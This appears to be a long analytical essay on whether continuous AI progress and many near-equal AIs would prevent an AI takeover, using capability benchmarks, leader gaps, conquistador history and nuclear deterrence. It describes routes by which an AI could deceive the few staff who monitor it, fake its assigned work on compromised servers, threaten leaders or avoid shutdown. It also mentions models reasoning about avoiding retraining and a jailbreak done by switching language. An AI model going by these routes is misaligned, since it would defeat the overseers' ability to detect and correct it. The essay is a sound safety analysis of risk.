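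In the comments, Collier withdrew some of the wording that had treated an intelligence explosion as essential to the book, but she still thought the story needed a sharp break between Sable and the systems before it. She also rejected the idea of a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world, because a takeover requires many things that raw intelligence may not supply, such as biological experiments that take time. She expected a wide range of ability in which AI exceeds human experts but cannot take over alone, and thought that what happened in that range would depend on how people and other AIs responded.

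Another commenter replied that Sable's abilities were new only in degree. The book mentions that AI models had been caught as early as 2024 thinking about how to avoid retraining, and Sable is the first to find a plan that works. Its improvements come from three technical advances, which the commenter thought comparable to those between recent generations of real models. Collier responded that if Sable is only a stronger version of existing systems, it is unclear why what people have learned from those systems would be useless against it, and if it is something else, the story contains a jump after all. The commenter answered that safeguards have often failed in unexpected ways. In one of the book's examples, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and users later got around the training by asking in Portuguese.

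The philosopher William MacAskill had a related disagreement with Rob Bensinger, a defender of the book. Bensinger said that Yudkowsky and Soares consider present safety work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it was insufficient, especially since future researchers could have help from AI of roughly human ability. He did not think gradual progress made things safe, and in the same reply he allowed that the risk of an AI takeover might be anywhere from 1% to 40%.

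Collier's objection is strong against its target, the book's near-certainty. But as the asteroid comparison shows, smooth progress doesn't remove the line between a takeover attempt that fails and one that succeeds. AI capability can reach this line in small steps, and crossing it would still be irreversible. As Collier says, where the line lies depends on what the AI is up against, so other AIs of nearly equal capability and good defences could raise it a lot without eliminating it.

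### Measurements of current AI systems

Three widely used measures give different impressions of how smooth recent progress has been.

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The research group Epoch AI produces it. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. In its September 2026 update, Epoch estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore shows one change of pace in this period and no obvious jump. However, averaging many tests tends to smooth out sudden gains in any one skill, including a dangerous one.

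METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later revised some recent values downwards. Several readings from 2026 suggest that the horizon has been doubling about every four months. In May 2026 METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails, and it is running out of such tasks for the best models. A jump from 16 hours to several weeks would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress on this measure.

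Progress looks much more abrupt on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that humans can solve all of the puzzles. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September. The models got all three scores without special help from their developers. On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9% with additional software that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. So new software around an existing model can also raise its score abruptly.

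At the rate Epoch reports, its index would have risen by only about seven points in those six months. Part of the difference may be due to developers working on this kind of puzzle once the test was public. Even so, the rise was not a single leap, because a system that scored about half as high as Astra came out six weeks earlier.

### Smooth ability and sudden success

Steady progress can produce a steep rise in test scores because a test may require many things to go right. Suppose a task has 50 steps, an AI must get every one right, and each step succeeds or fails independently. If the AI's reliability on each step is *r*, its chance of completing the task is *r*⁵⁰. An AI that is 90% reliable on each step completes the task about 0.5% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable completes it about 60% of the time.

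Getting from the first AI to the second doesn't require a jump in the underlying ability. In the following table, the error rate on each step halves every six months.

| Months from the start (illustrative) | Reliability on each step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 95% | 8% |
| 12 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 18 | 98.75% | 53% |
| 24 | 99.4% | 73% |

In the last column, the AI goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding within a year and a half, a change that someone watching the middle column could have predicted. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

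Real tasks are more forgiving than this one because an AI can often notice and correct its mistakes. An AI attempting a takeover would probably have less room for error, at least on steps where a mistake would alert people who could shut it down.

A takeover depends on the whole attempt succeeding against the opposition it would meet at the time. The chance of that could rise much more steeply than underlying ability, where the evidence for smooth progress is strongest. A predecessor that was 95% reliable on each step would be only slightly worse per step, and people could learn a good deal by studying it. But if defending against the attack also took 50 steps in a row, the predecessor would usually fail at that too.

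It would be far more useful for defensive work that divides into short, separate jobs. An AI that is 95% reliable could complete about 95 out of 100 such jobs, such as checking 100 machines for a known fault, although an attacker might need only one of the other five. Defences can also lengthen the attacker's task. If they doubled it from 50 steps to 100, an AI that is 99% reliable at each step would succeed about 37% of the time instead of 60%. At the pace in the table, the attacker would be back to 60% in six months.

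## How much continuity the argument needs

Smooth progress in AI is a fact about the best system in existence at each moment. It doesn't settle who has that system, who has to make do with an older one, or what anyone has done with either. For the crowded-world argument to work, four gaps have to stay small:

- the gap between successive models, so that people have studied something close to the dangerous AI before it arrives;
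- the gap between the leading developer and its rivals, so that someone independent of the leader has AI nearly as good;
- the gap between a developer's best internal model and the best model it lets others use;
- the gap between the models defenders could use and the ones they have put to work.

Any of these gaps can be wide even when research advances steadily. Suppose better methods double capability every four months, but a developer trains a new model only once a year. Each model is then eight times as capable as the last, with no intermediate models to learn from.

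The delays also add up. Suppose capability doubles at the same pace and the leader's newest internal model launches an attack. The nearest rival is three months behind, it tests its models for two months before selling them, and power companies take six months to install what they buy. The AI guarding the power stations is eleven months behind the attacker, and the attacker is about 6.7 times as capable. In an emergency, the rival could put its own internal model to work at once. That would cut the delay to three months, but nobody would have used that model to secure the power stations before the attack.

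This example involves both a *clock-time lead* and a *capability margin*. The lead is the time, in months or years, that a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. The margin is how much more the leader can do than the follower at the same moment. Kokotajlo once made a case for decisive strategic advantage that depended on confusing the two, and later found the mistake himself.

### A thirty-year lead in a faster world

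In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo compared the military strength of states using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, moved back in time, would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier.

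His evidence was mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he believed that one ship of a new type could often beat every older ship combined. In a dogfight with planes thirty years older, modern fighters would be limited only by their ammunition. Yet no state took over the world, because a few great powers always stayed close to the technological frontier and kept one another in check.

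Kokotajlo reasoned that if a thirty-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough in a world changing 10 times as fast. At 100 times the speed, the lead would need to be only 0.3 years, or just under four months. He considered leads of this length quite normal in technology.

The leader would also have to keep its lead. Kokotajlo expected the top AI companies to "go quiet" at some point, still learning from public research but no longer sharing their own discoveries. He doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, since they would still depend on people in ordinary human organisations. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. He also didn't expect the leader to have to sell its secrets for income. The AI laboratory DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year at the time, and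 its parent company kept funding it.

England once tried by law to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. Rivals might pool their research against the leader, but he thought this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depended so much on a few talented people talking face to face.

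He imagined a one-year lead shrinking to six months partway through the takeoff, and compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he assumed, six months would correspond to only 5 to 50 years. The lower part of that range is well short of the 30 years his argument relies on.

One reader objected to the German example because the army of 1939 relied on foreign trade, including goods that the Soviet Union supplied until 1941. Tsarist Russia could not have supplied the same goods, and the industry of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality, so German tanks would have advanced easily until they ran out of petrol. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganised its supplies within a year or two, but he eventually conceded that the reader might be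 right. An AI with designs decades ahead of everyone else's could be in a similar position if it still needed chips and electricity from the people it was fighting.

The thirty-year figure also comes from states that were already large. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about one part in 100,000 of the world economy, so it would presumably need a longer lead than Germany or have to grow enormously first.

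### Leads in ideas and leads in time

A few months after publishing the post, Kokotajlo noticed that he had made a more basic mistake by treating a lead measured in secret ideas as if it were a lead measured in years. He explained the mistake in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage).

His correction uses a simple model in which several projects discover ideas and can either publish or hoard each one. A project can use its own hoarded ideas and all public ones, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it discovers new ones.

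Suppose first that every project keeps all its ideas to itself. The leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and each doubles its stock every year. After three years the leader has 1,600 and the follower has 800. The lead has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind.

Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating one after the other on a ramp to a motorway. If they enter the ramp three seconds apart, they are still three seconds apart on the motorway, but the distance between them has grown. To use invented speeds, if each car accelerates from 10 to 30 metres a second, the gap grows from about 30 metres to 90.

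Projects share some of their discoveries, though. If the leader makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, most of what speeds it up also speeds up its rivals. In the car comparison, this is like a strong wind pushing both cars. By the time they reach 30 metres a second, the distance between them has grown only slightly. If it is still roughly 30 metres, the second car is now only one second behind.

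The same thing happens to a lead in research. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and a follower gains 10 new ideas a year, so the follower is three years behind. If the follower starts gaining 100 ideas a year and the leader still has 30 secrets, the lead falls to 0.3 years. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secrets. Kokotajlo concluded that for a project making only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

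This undid the main step of his 2019 argument. He wrote in the comments that the corrected reasoning led to almost the opposite conclusion, because widely shared progress would automatically create a strong force against decisive advantage.

However, another commenter asked whether the ability to take over would depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and that a better model would work this way. If so, a shorter lead in time is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose it takes 300 secret ideas to dominate the world. A leader with 30 has a tenth of what it needs, whether those ideas put it three years ahead or four months. If faster progress shortens the lead in time but the leader still has 30 secret ideas, it is no closer to dominance and no further from it.

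Kokotajlo didn't give up on decisive advantage altogether. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one corporation to gain it. He also imagined such a corporation using AI-assisted lobbying and activism to gain control of the United States government instead of fighting it. According to the review, Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a smaller body such as a company could.

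### The same lead at ten times the speed

If capability doubles every *D* months, a clock-time lead of *L* months gives a capability margin of 2^(*L*/*D*). The following table shows the margin for a doubling time of four months, which is roughly how fast METR's time horizon has been growing, and then the margin if everyone's progress speeds up tenfold.

| Lead now (illustrative) | Capability margin now | Margin after the speed-up, if the lead in months persists | Lead after the speed-up, if only the margin persists |
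|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 5.7 times | 3 days |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | About 180 times | 9 days |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | About 33,000 times | 18 days |

Equally continuous progress can leave a rival far behind the leader or close to it. Today, the leader is about 1.7 times as capable as a rival three months behind. If the rival is still three months behind when capability doubles every twelve days, the leader will be about 180 times as capable. If the leader is instead still 1.7 times as capable at that point, the rival will be only nine days behind.

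An AI that can complete tasks 180 times as long is not necessarily 180 times as powerful in a conflict, and it could face obstacles that better planning does little to remove. But the last two columns differ so much that a forecast of "a three-month lead" means very little without a forecast of how fast capability will be growing at the time.

The right column to use depends on the cause of the delay. If rivals are behind because they lack a few ideas, and most new ideas are public, faster research shortens the delay as Kokotajlo's correction predicts. Delays that depend on how fast people work shrink much less. A hospital that needs six months to approve and install new security software may still need six months when its suppliers' research speeds up tenfold. The last row of the table would then describe the gap between an attacker and the software defending the hospital.

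Spying may be another delay of this kind. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that ideas would become easier to hoard if research sped up but the social process of leaking and stealing secrets did not. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter. He was unsure whether it could outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads, but he thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of rapid growth.

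### Measured leads

The gap between rival developers is the easiest of the four to measure. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are particularly relevant because defenders can use them without the leader's permission. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and around 7 points.

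These months and points don't quite match. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so an 8-point gain takes seven months. One reason may be that people usually measure such lags by looking backwards. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses a different index, finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as each new open one. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. A defender would need to know how long an open model will take to reach 60, which the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure.

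The gap may also be wider than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private test results and concluded that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference could come from errors in the private tests, because people running them on Chinese open models may use outside hosting companies, and hosting faults can lower the scores. If public tests do underestimate the gap by that much, four months becomes nearly eight, and the margin in the illustration above rises from two to almost four.

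The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Open models are about seven months behind on this test, and the best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. A defender who needed that skill would be worse off than the overall index implies.

Where developers are located also matters, because a government could stop every developer in its own country from helping defenders elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

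Competition among the leading companies has become closer since GPT-4, which stayed at the top of the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay, a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

Those figures are for individual models, and a company that replaces its own best model keeps its lead. In the September 2026 table from Epoch AI, the top place passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held it. OpenAI had three spells at the top of about six months or more each, so a company can hold the lead much longer than the seven-week figure suggests.

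They have not been far ahead during these spells. At the end of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 4 points above the best model from any other company, or about three and a half months of progress at the usual rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook it in June by less than one point, and in Epoch's July edition Fable 5 was still slightly below it. Differences this small are within the index's margin of error.

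An index can score only the models its makers can test. Epoch's table from May 2026 includes AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system, but marks it as unreleased and gives it no score. A company that kept its best model to itself for six months, or let only a few partners use it, could appear no further ahead than one that released everything immediately. The index also doesn't measure how many hospitals or power companies use any of these models. The measured leads are therefore little help with two of the four gaps, the two that matter most to someone preparing a defence.

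### Why growth figures are a poor substitute

World output might seem to capture what the model scores leave out, because AI can raise output only if people use it. This is part of the appeal of Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires a complete four-year doubling of output before the first one-year doubling. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that the world could lose control of AI before growth sped up at all. (GDP is gross domestic product, the usual measure of output.)

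He was interested in what he called the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Better AI would cause both this and faster growth, but the two might require different abilities and take different lengths of time. For growth to speed up, firms have to design products, build factories and compete with established businesses, and AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for almost any job, but it could still secretly plan strategy for a political faction. An AI might also bring about the point of no return just by convincing officials that its safety training had worked and that those asking for more safeguards were paranoid.

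Output could also stay flat if rival superpowers kept their best AI off the market. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the post, added that major new technologies such as the steam engine can even reduce output at first, because firms have to go through costly restructuring before they see the benefits.

Kokotajlo used European colonialism as his historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and growth didn't really take off until around 1850. In his reading, the balance of power had shifted decisively before growth accelerated.

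Population figures, a rough guide to economic growth before industrialization, weaken this evidence. A critic pointed out that Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, so growth had already accelerated in one of the conquering countries. Kokotajlo accepted that history supported his view less than he had thought. Christiano still expected growth to speed up before any point of no return, partly because firms could develop AI products much faster than earlier inventions, and so could profit from each generation of AI before a much better one arrived.

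Even so, the world can be more or less prepared than the pace of economic growth suggests. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, useful inventions take years to spread through the economy. Everyone can see AI improving, many developers are competing, and smaller failures have given plenty of warning, but growth then rises from 3% a year to 300% without a long period at 30%. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the world had years to prepare.

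In another scenario, a government takes over its country's main computing centres and works with a leading company to build a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it does little for the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise the people who might have restrained it. Output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This would count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though nobody outside the project ever had comparable AI.

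Kokotajlo proposed looking instead at five conditions in the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, how much the leading AI systems differ from one another, how worried people are, how widely progress is shared, and how far new technology has already upset the strategic situation. These are harder to measure than output, but several bear directly on the crowded-world argument. Growth in output doesn't show that AI systems differ, since an economy could grow by 20% a year even if every firm rented the same model from the same developer.

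The crowded-world argument therefore needs a stronger condition than continuity. When the AI attacks, its capability lead over everyone who resists it, counting only the tools they have actually put to work, must be too small for a takeover to succeed.

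## How large an advantage a takeover would need

The fourth premise of the crowded-world argument is that the dangerous AI's margin over everyone else combined is too small for a takeover. On one view of conflict, the AI would need more total power than everyone who resists it combined, which would be very hard to achieve among many near-equals. On another view, it would need an advantage only in whatever decides the outcome, such as weapons, hacking or persuasion, and could be far weaker overall. Two historical episodes are useful for comparing these views: the European conquests of the early sixteenth century, and the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

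### Three small conquests

In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo complained that people often use too simple a model of military takeover. His counterexamples come from a 2020 AI Impacts essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he ruled the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, which then carried most of the world's trade.

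These men had better technology than their opponents, but Kokotajlo didn't think the advantage was overwhelming. In several of Afonso's battles, the enemy had more cannons and gunpowder. Kokotajlo doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, so he attributed much of the invaders' success to strategy and diplomacy, which they had practised in earlier conquests. He concluded that an AI might take over with abilities that were "better, but not that much better" than those of other AIs, even in a slow takeoff. If he is right, the fourth premise could fail in a very crowded world.

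The main objection, which Matthew Barnett made in the comments, is that smallpox, not skill, destroyed the American empires. It killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off a civil war, and within a few years it had killed between 60% and 90% of the population. Barnett added that Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, and that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century.

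Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had made the empires 90% weaker, the lesson would only have changed from "a small force can conquer a region 10,000 times its size" to "1,000 times its size". Barnett thought this arithmetic was wrong, because a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command and may be unable to act together. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption" to his essay, then withdrew the caveat after reading three history books.

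The order of events supports each of them in part. Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and found his first allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs, but he captured their capital, Tenochtitlán, only afterwards. In Peru, the epidemic came first. Afonso is the best evidence for Kokotajlo because he had no help from plague or civil war. But his case is also the least like a takeover, since he took ports and left the region's great empires standing. The caveat may not matter much for AI, since a fast takeoff could easily be chaotic.

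Local allies are a more serious problem for the comparison. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so his own men were around 1% of his army. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000, which made it a battle between two large coalitions of similar size. Cortés's allies resented Aztec rule and were fighting to end it. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with them. In *The Aztec Empire*, a paper in an undergraduate history journal, Gardiner treats the empire's fall as a case of defection. He also warns that Spanish writers recast the conquest as a just war and made the native people seem childlike, which is a reason to be careful with stories of brilliant Spaniards outwitting naive locals.

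Total strength mattered in Mexico, but most of the winning side's strength came from allies with their own aims. Cortés needed enough of an advantage to lead a coalition and then dominate it, which is much less than he would have needed to defeat everyone in Mexico with his own men.

### One crucial skill, or a great many copies

An AI might also win without allies if it had one sufficiently dangerous ability. In a 2016 blog post, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala argued that what matters is whether some offensive ability of the AI, such as biological warfare, exceeds humanity's ability to defend against it. He thought debates about how far AI can rise above human intelligence may be beside the point. If attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one crucial skill could be enough. He quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that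 attackers tend to benefit from new technology first because laws, ethics and bureaucracy don't slow them down. Schneier also thinks that society still usually wins, since attackers can't do enough damage to bring it down.

Sotala described several things that would raise or lower the advantage an AI would need. An AI that depends on human-run power stations can't destroy civilisation without destroying itself, unless it has the means to rebuild. An AI that cares about people alive today would have to find a less destructive method, which might take more skill. But an AI that expects its operators to shut it down soon might attack before it is sure it could survive alone.

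The need to rebuild is probably the biggest obstacle for an early AI with a single dangerous skill, but it may shrink over time. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on the post, pointed out that infrastructure will become more automated, making it easier for an AI to survive without people. A slow takeoff would allow more time both for this automation and for preparing defences.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argued that an AI might not need to be better than people at anything to take over. He imagined a system that can do any work a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Cotra, he calculated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal roughly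 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research how to run more copies on the same chips.

This route to victory relies on total power and needs no dramatic invention. But Karnofsky compares AIs with people, and he assumes that AIs across the world would coordinate. He argues that a balance of power between the many companies and governments with AI wouldn't help if the AIs worked together against humanity. If they don't coordinate, his calculation applies to the AI's rivals too. Suppose a developer has a quarter of the world's AI chips, and its rivals have the rest and oppose it. At equal efficiency, the copies of its AI would be outnumbered three to one. Its software would have to be three times as efficient to match the rivals' numbers, and more than that to win by numbers alone.

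### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb is one of the clearest examples in modern history of superiority in one respect. Only the United States had it from the first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (dates from Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*). Yet the United States didn't come to dominate the world, or even prevent the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

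One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. Paul Avey's chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* puts the stockpile at 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. About a month after Hiroshima, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Military planners later estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400. President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned in 1947 how few there were, according to a witness quoted in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002).

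Using the bombs would also have been difficult. Avey reports that until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 needed almost two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack, no crew hit its target. Meanwhile the Soviet army had 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month. American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months.

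In May 1949 a committee of senior officers estimated what an atomic attack would achieve if every planned bomb reached its target in 70 Soviet cities (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). They expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but not surrender. They thought the attack would make most Soviet people more willing to fight, and that the army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, though fuel shortages would weaken it later.

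Avey argues that the American nuclear monopoly did make Soviet leaders cautious. They gave up their request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew their troops from Iran in 1946 and dropped their demands on Turkey. They blockaded the Western sectors of Berlin in 1948, but when the Americans got round the blockade, they accepted defeat instead of going to war. Avey acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a possible American nuclear response in their decisions about Berlin.

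The American government was also unwilling to do everything it could. Gentile, in an article on postwar air strategy, writes that the idea of a preventive war spread widely but conflicted with a powerful American ideal of never striking first. An AI seeking control of the world might have no such ideal. The American atomic monopoly is good evidence that a revolutionary weapon needs numbers, delivery and support before it can decide a war, but weaker evidence of what a ruthless actor could have done. The stockpile grew thirteenfold in the last two years of the monopoly, and a ruthless government with a few more years' lead might have achieved much more.

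### AI and nuclear deterrence

Any attempt at open conquest today would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A state can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considered whether AI could eliminate a state's ability to strike back. An attacker would have to destroy the weapons before launch, cut the communications that control them, or intercept the missiles after launch.

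AI could help with all of this by combining data from many sensors, but they think deterrence will probably hold. Submarines are quiet, the oceans are enormous, and seawater blocks radar. One submarine that escapes could carry as many as 200 warheads. Defenders can also use cheap measures that don't require advanced AI, such as decoys and netting over roads to hide mobile launchers. Cutting communications might only delay retaliation, because British submarines carry sealed instructions for use if the government has been destroyed.

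The attacker also can't test its malware on the real command networks, because the other side could take the test for the start of a war. It has to practise on a model, which is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of systems that its enemy keeps secret. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and the attacker believes it has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it has about a 60% chance of destroying all ten. At 99% for each, it has about a 90% chance, but it can't check either the 95% or the 99% figure before it attacks.

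An AI attempting a takeover by another route would have a similar problem. It could practise some steps on real people and networks, but each trial would risk exposing it, and it could never test the whole plan against the world's combined response. The AI may get only one try at a takeover, just as humanity may get only one try at aligning a superintelligence.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is less confident that deterrence will survive. He thinks a disarming strike has been impractical mainly because of its cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for far less than the defender must spend to stop them. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 for one side only, that side could afford to build more interceptors than its enemy could build missiles. Pimpale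 expects that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, allowing the leader to build large networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors.

His own figures don't quite support this. At the two launch companies he examines, research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. Even if AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to make manufacturing and components much cheaper. Pimpale gives reasons to expect this, including the high cost of testing parts made in small numbers, but it is an additional assumption. Rivals could also see such networks being built. Winter-Levy thinks a sudden improvement in analysing existing intelligence data is more likely to go unnoticed, and that a fast takeoff could create dangerous periods before other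 states adapt.

Experts also disagree about how complete a first strike must be. On the traditional view, destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons is of little use because the rest could still devastate the attacker. Others see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. An AI might not care about cities at all, but it would still need power stations and chip factories, which a nuclear war could also destroy.

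Karnofsky suggests that AIs with a secure base and enough destructive power could also deter people from attacking them, as many small countries do now. But the power to deter an attack isn't enough to make others obey. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet they have little ability to force it to do things it strongly opposes. An AI could use a single threat of destruction to avoid being shut down long before it could use one to rule the world.

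### Capture from within

An AI could gain control of a company or government without defeating it. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital through him. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor at their first meeting. At the decisive moment, each had to be stronger than the people around the emperor, not the whole empire. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company won the Battle of Plassey after persuading the commander of the Bengal ruler's army to change sides.

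Karnofsky describes two ways AIs might do something similar. They could win over or threaten political leaders and the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs. Or they could compromise a company's servers, so that they seemed to be doing their assigned work while pursuing their own plans.

When an AI deceives the company that runs it, its relevant opponents are the people and systems that could notice the deception and act on it. Suppose only 40 of a company's 5,000 employees understand how it monitors its AI, and they rely on summaries that the AI writes. The AI then has to deceive only those 40 people. Ten rival companies may have equally good AIs, but those AIs can't help stop the deception unless someone lets them inspect the servers. One independent monitor inside the company would be much more useful here than near-equal AIs outside it.

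Control gained this way can be fragile. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlán rebelled, and Cortés had to fight his way out of the city with heavy losses. Manco Inca, the Spaniards' puppet ruler in Peru, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of reinforcements. A modern state also has many officials, courts and commanders who might refuse orders, although an AI that already did much of their work would depend less on their cooperation. An AI that captured one state would still face the others, some with nuclear weapons, but it would have the position of a great power and might be able to pull further ahead from there.

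### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's "point of no return" could come well before the takeover itself. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532, but Spanish control wasn't complete until 1572. Sometime in those forty years the Incas lost any realistic chance of driving the Spaniards out, and that moment would have been hard to recognise at the time. It wasn't necessarily the emperor's capture, since the Aztecs expelled Cortés after he had captured their ruler.

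This affects when the defenders need to be strong. Pimpale argues that a country falling behind in AI can still disrupt its rival's supply chain or training, but only if it acts early. Once the lead is large enough, he argues, the rival will already have trained its most capable systems. Clear warnings might also come too late. Karnofsky compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success.

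An AI could pass the point of no return while still too weak to win an open war. It might have secured its own servers, made itself essential to an army or power grid, and won the trust of the officials who would have to order a shutdown. Measuring its advantage on the day of the attack would then be misleading, because much of the opposition could no longer act.

The advantage needed varies greatly by route. The margins in the following table are rough judgements based on the cases above, not measurements.

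| Route | Margin it seems to need | How uncertain this is |
|---|---|---|
| Open force | Very large. The AI needs more usable power than everyone who resists, and some answer to nuclear retaliation. | High. Allies could supply most of the strength, as they did for Cortés. Pimpale thinks AI could make a disarming strike affordable, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold. |
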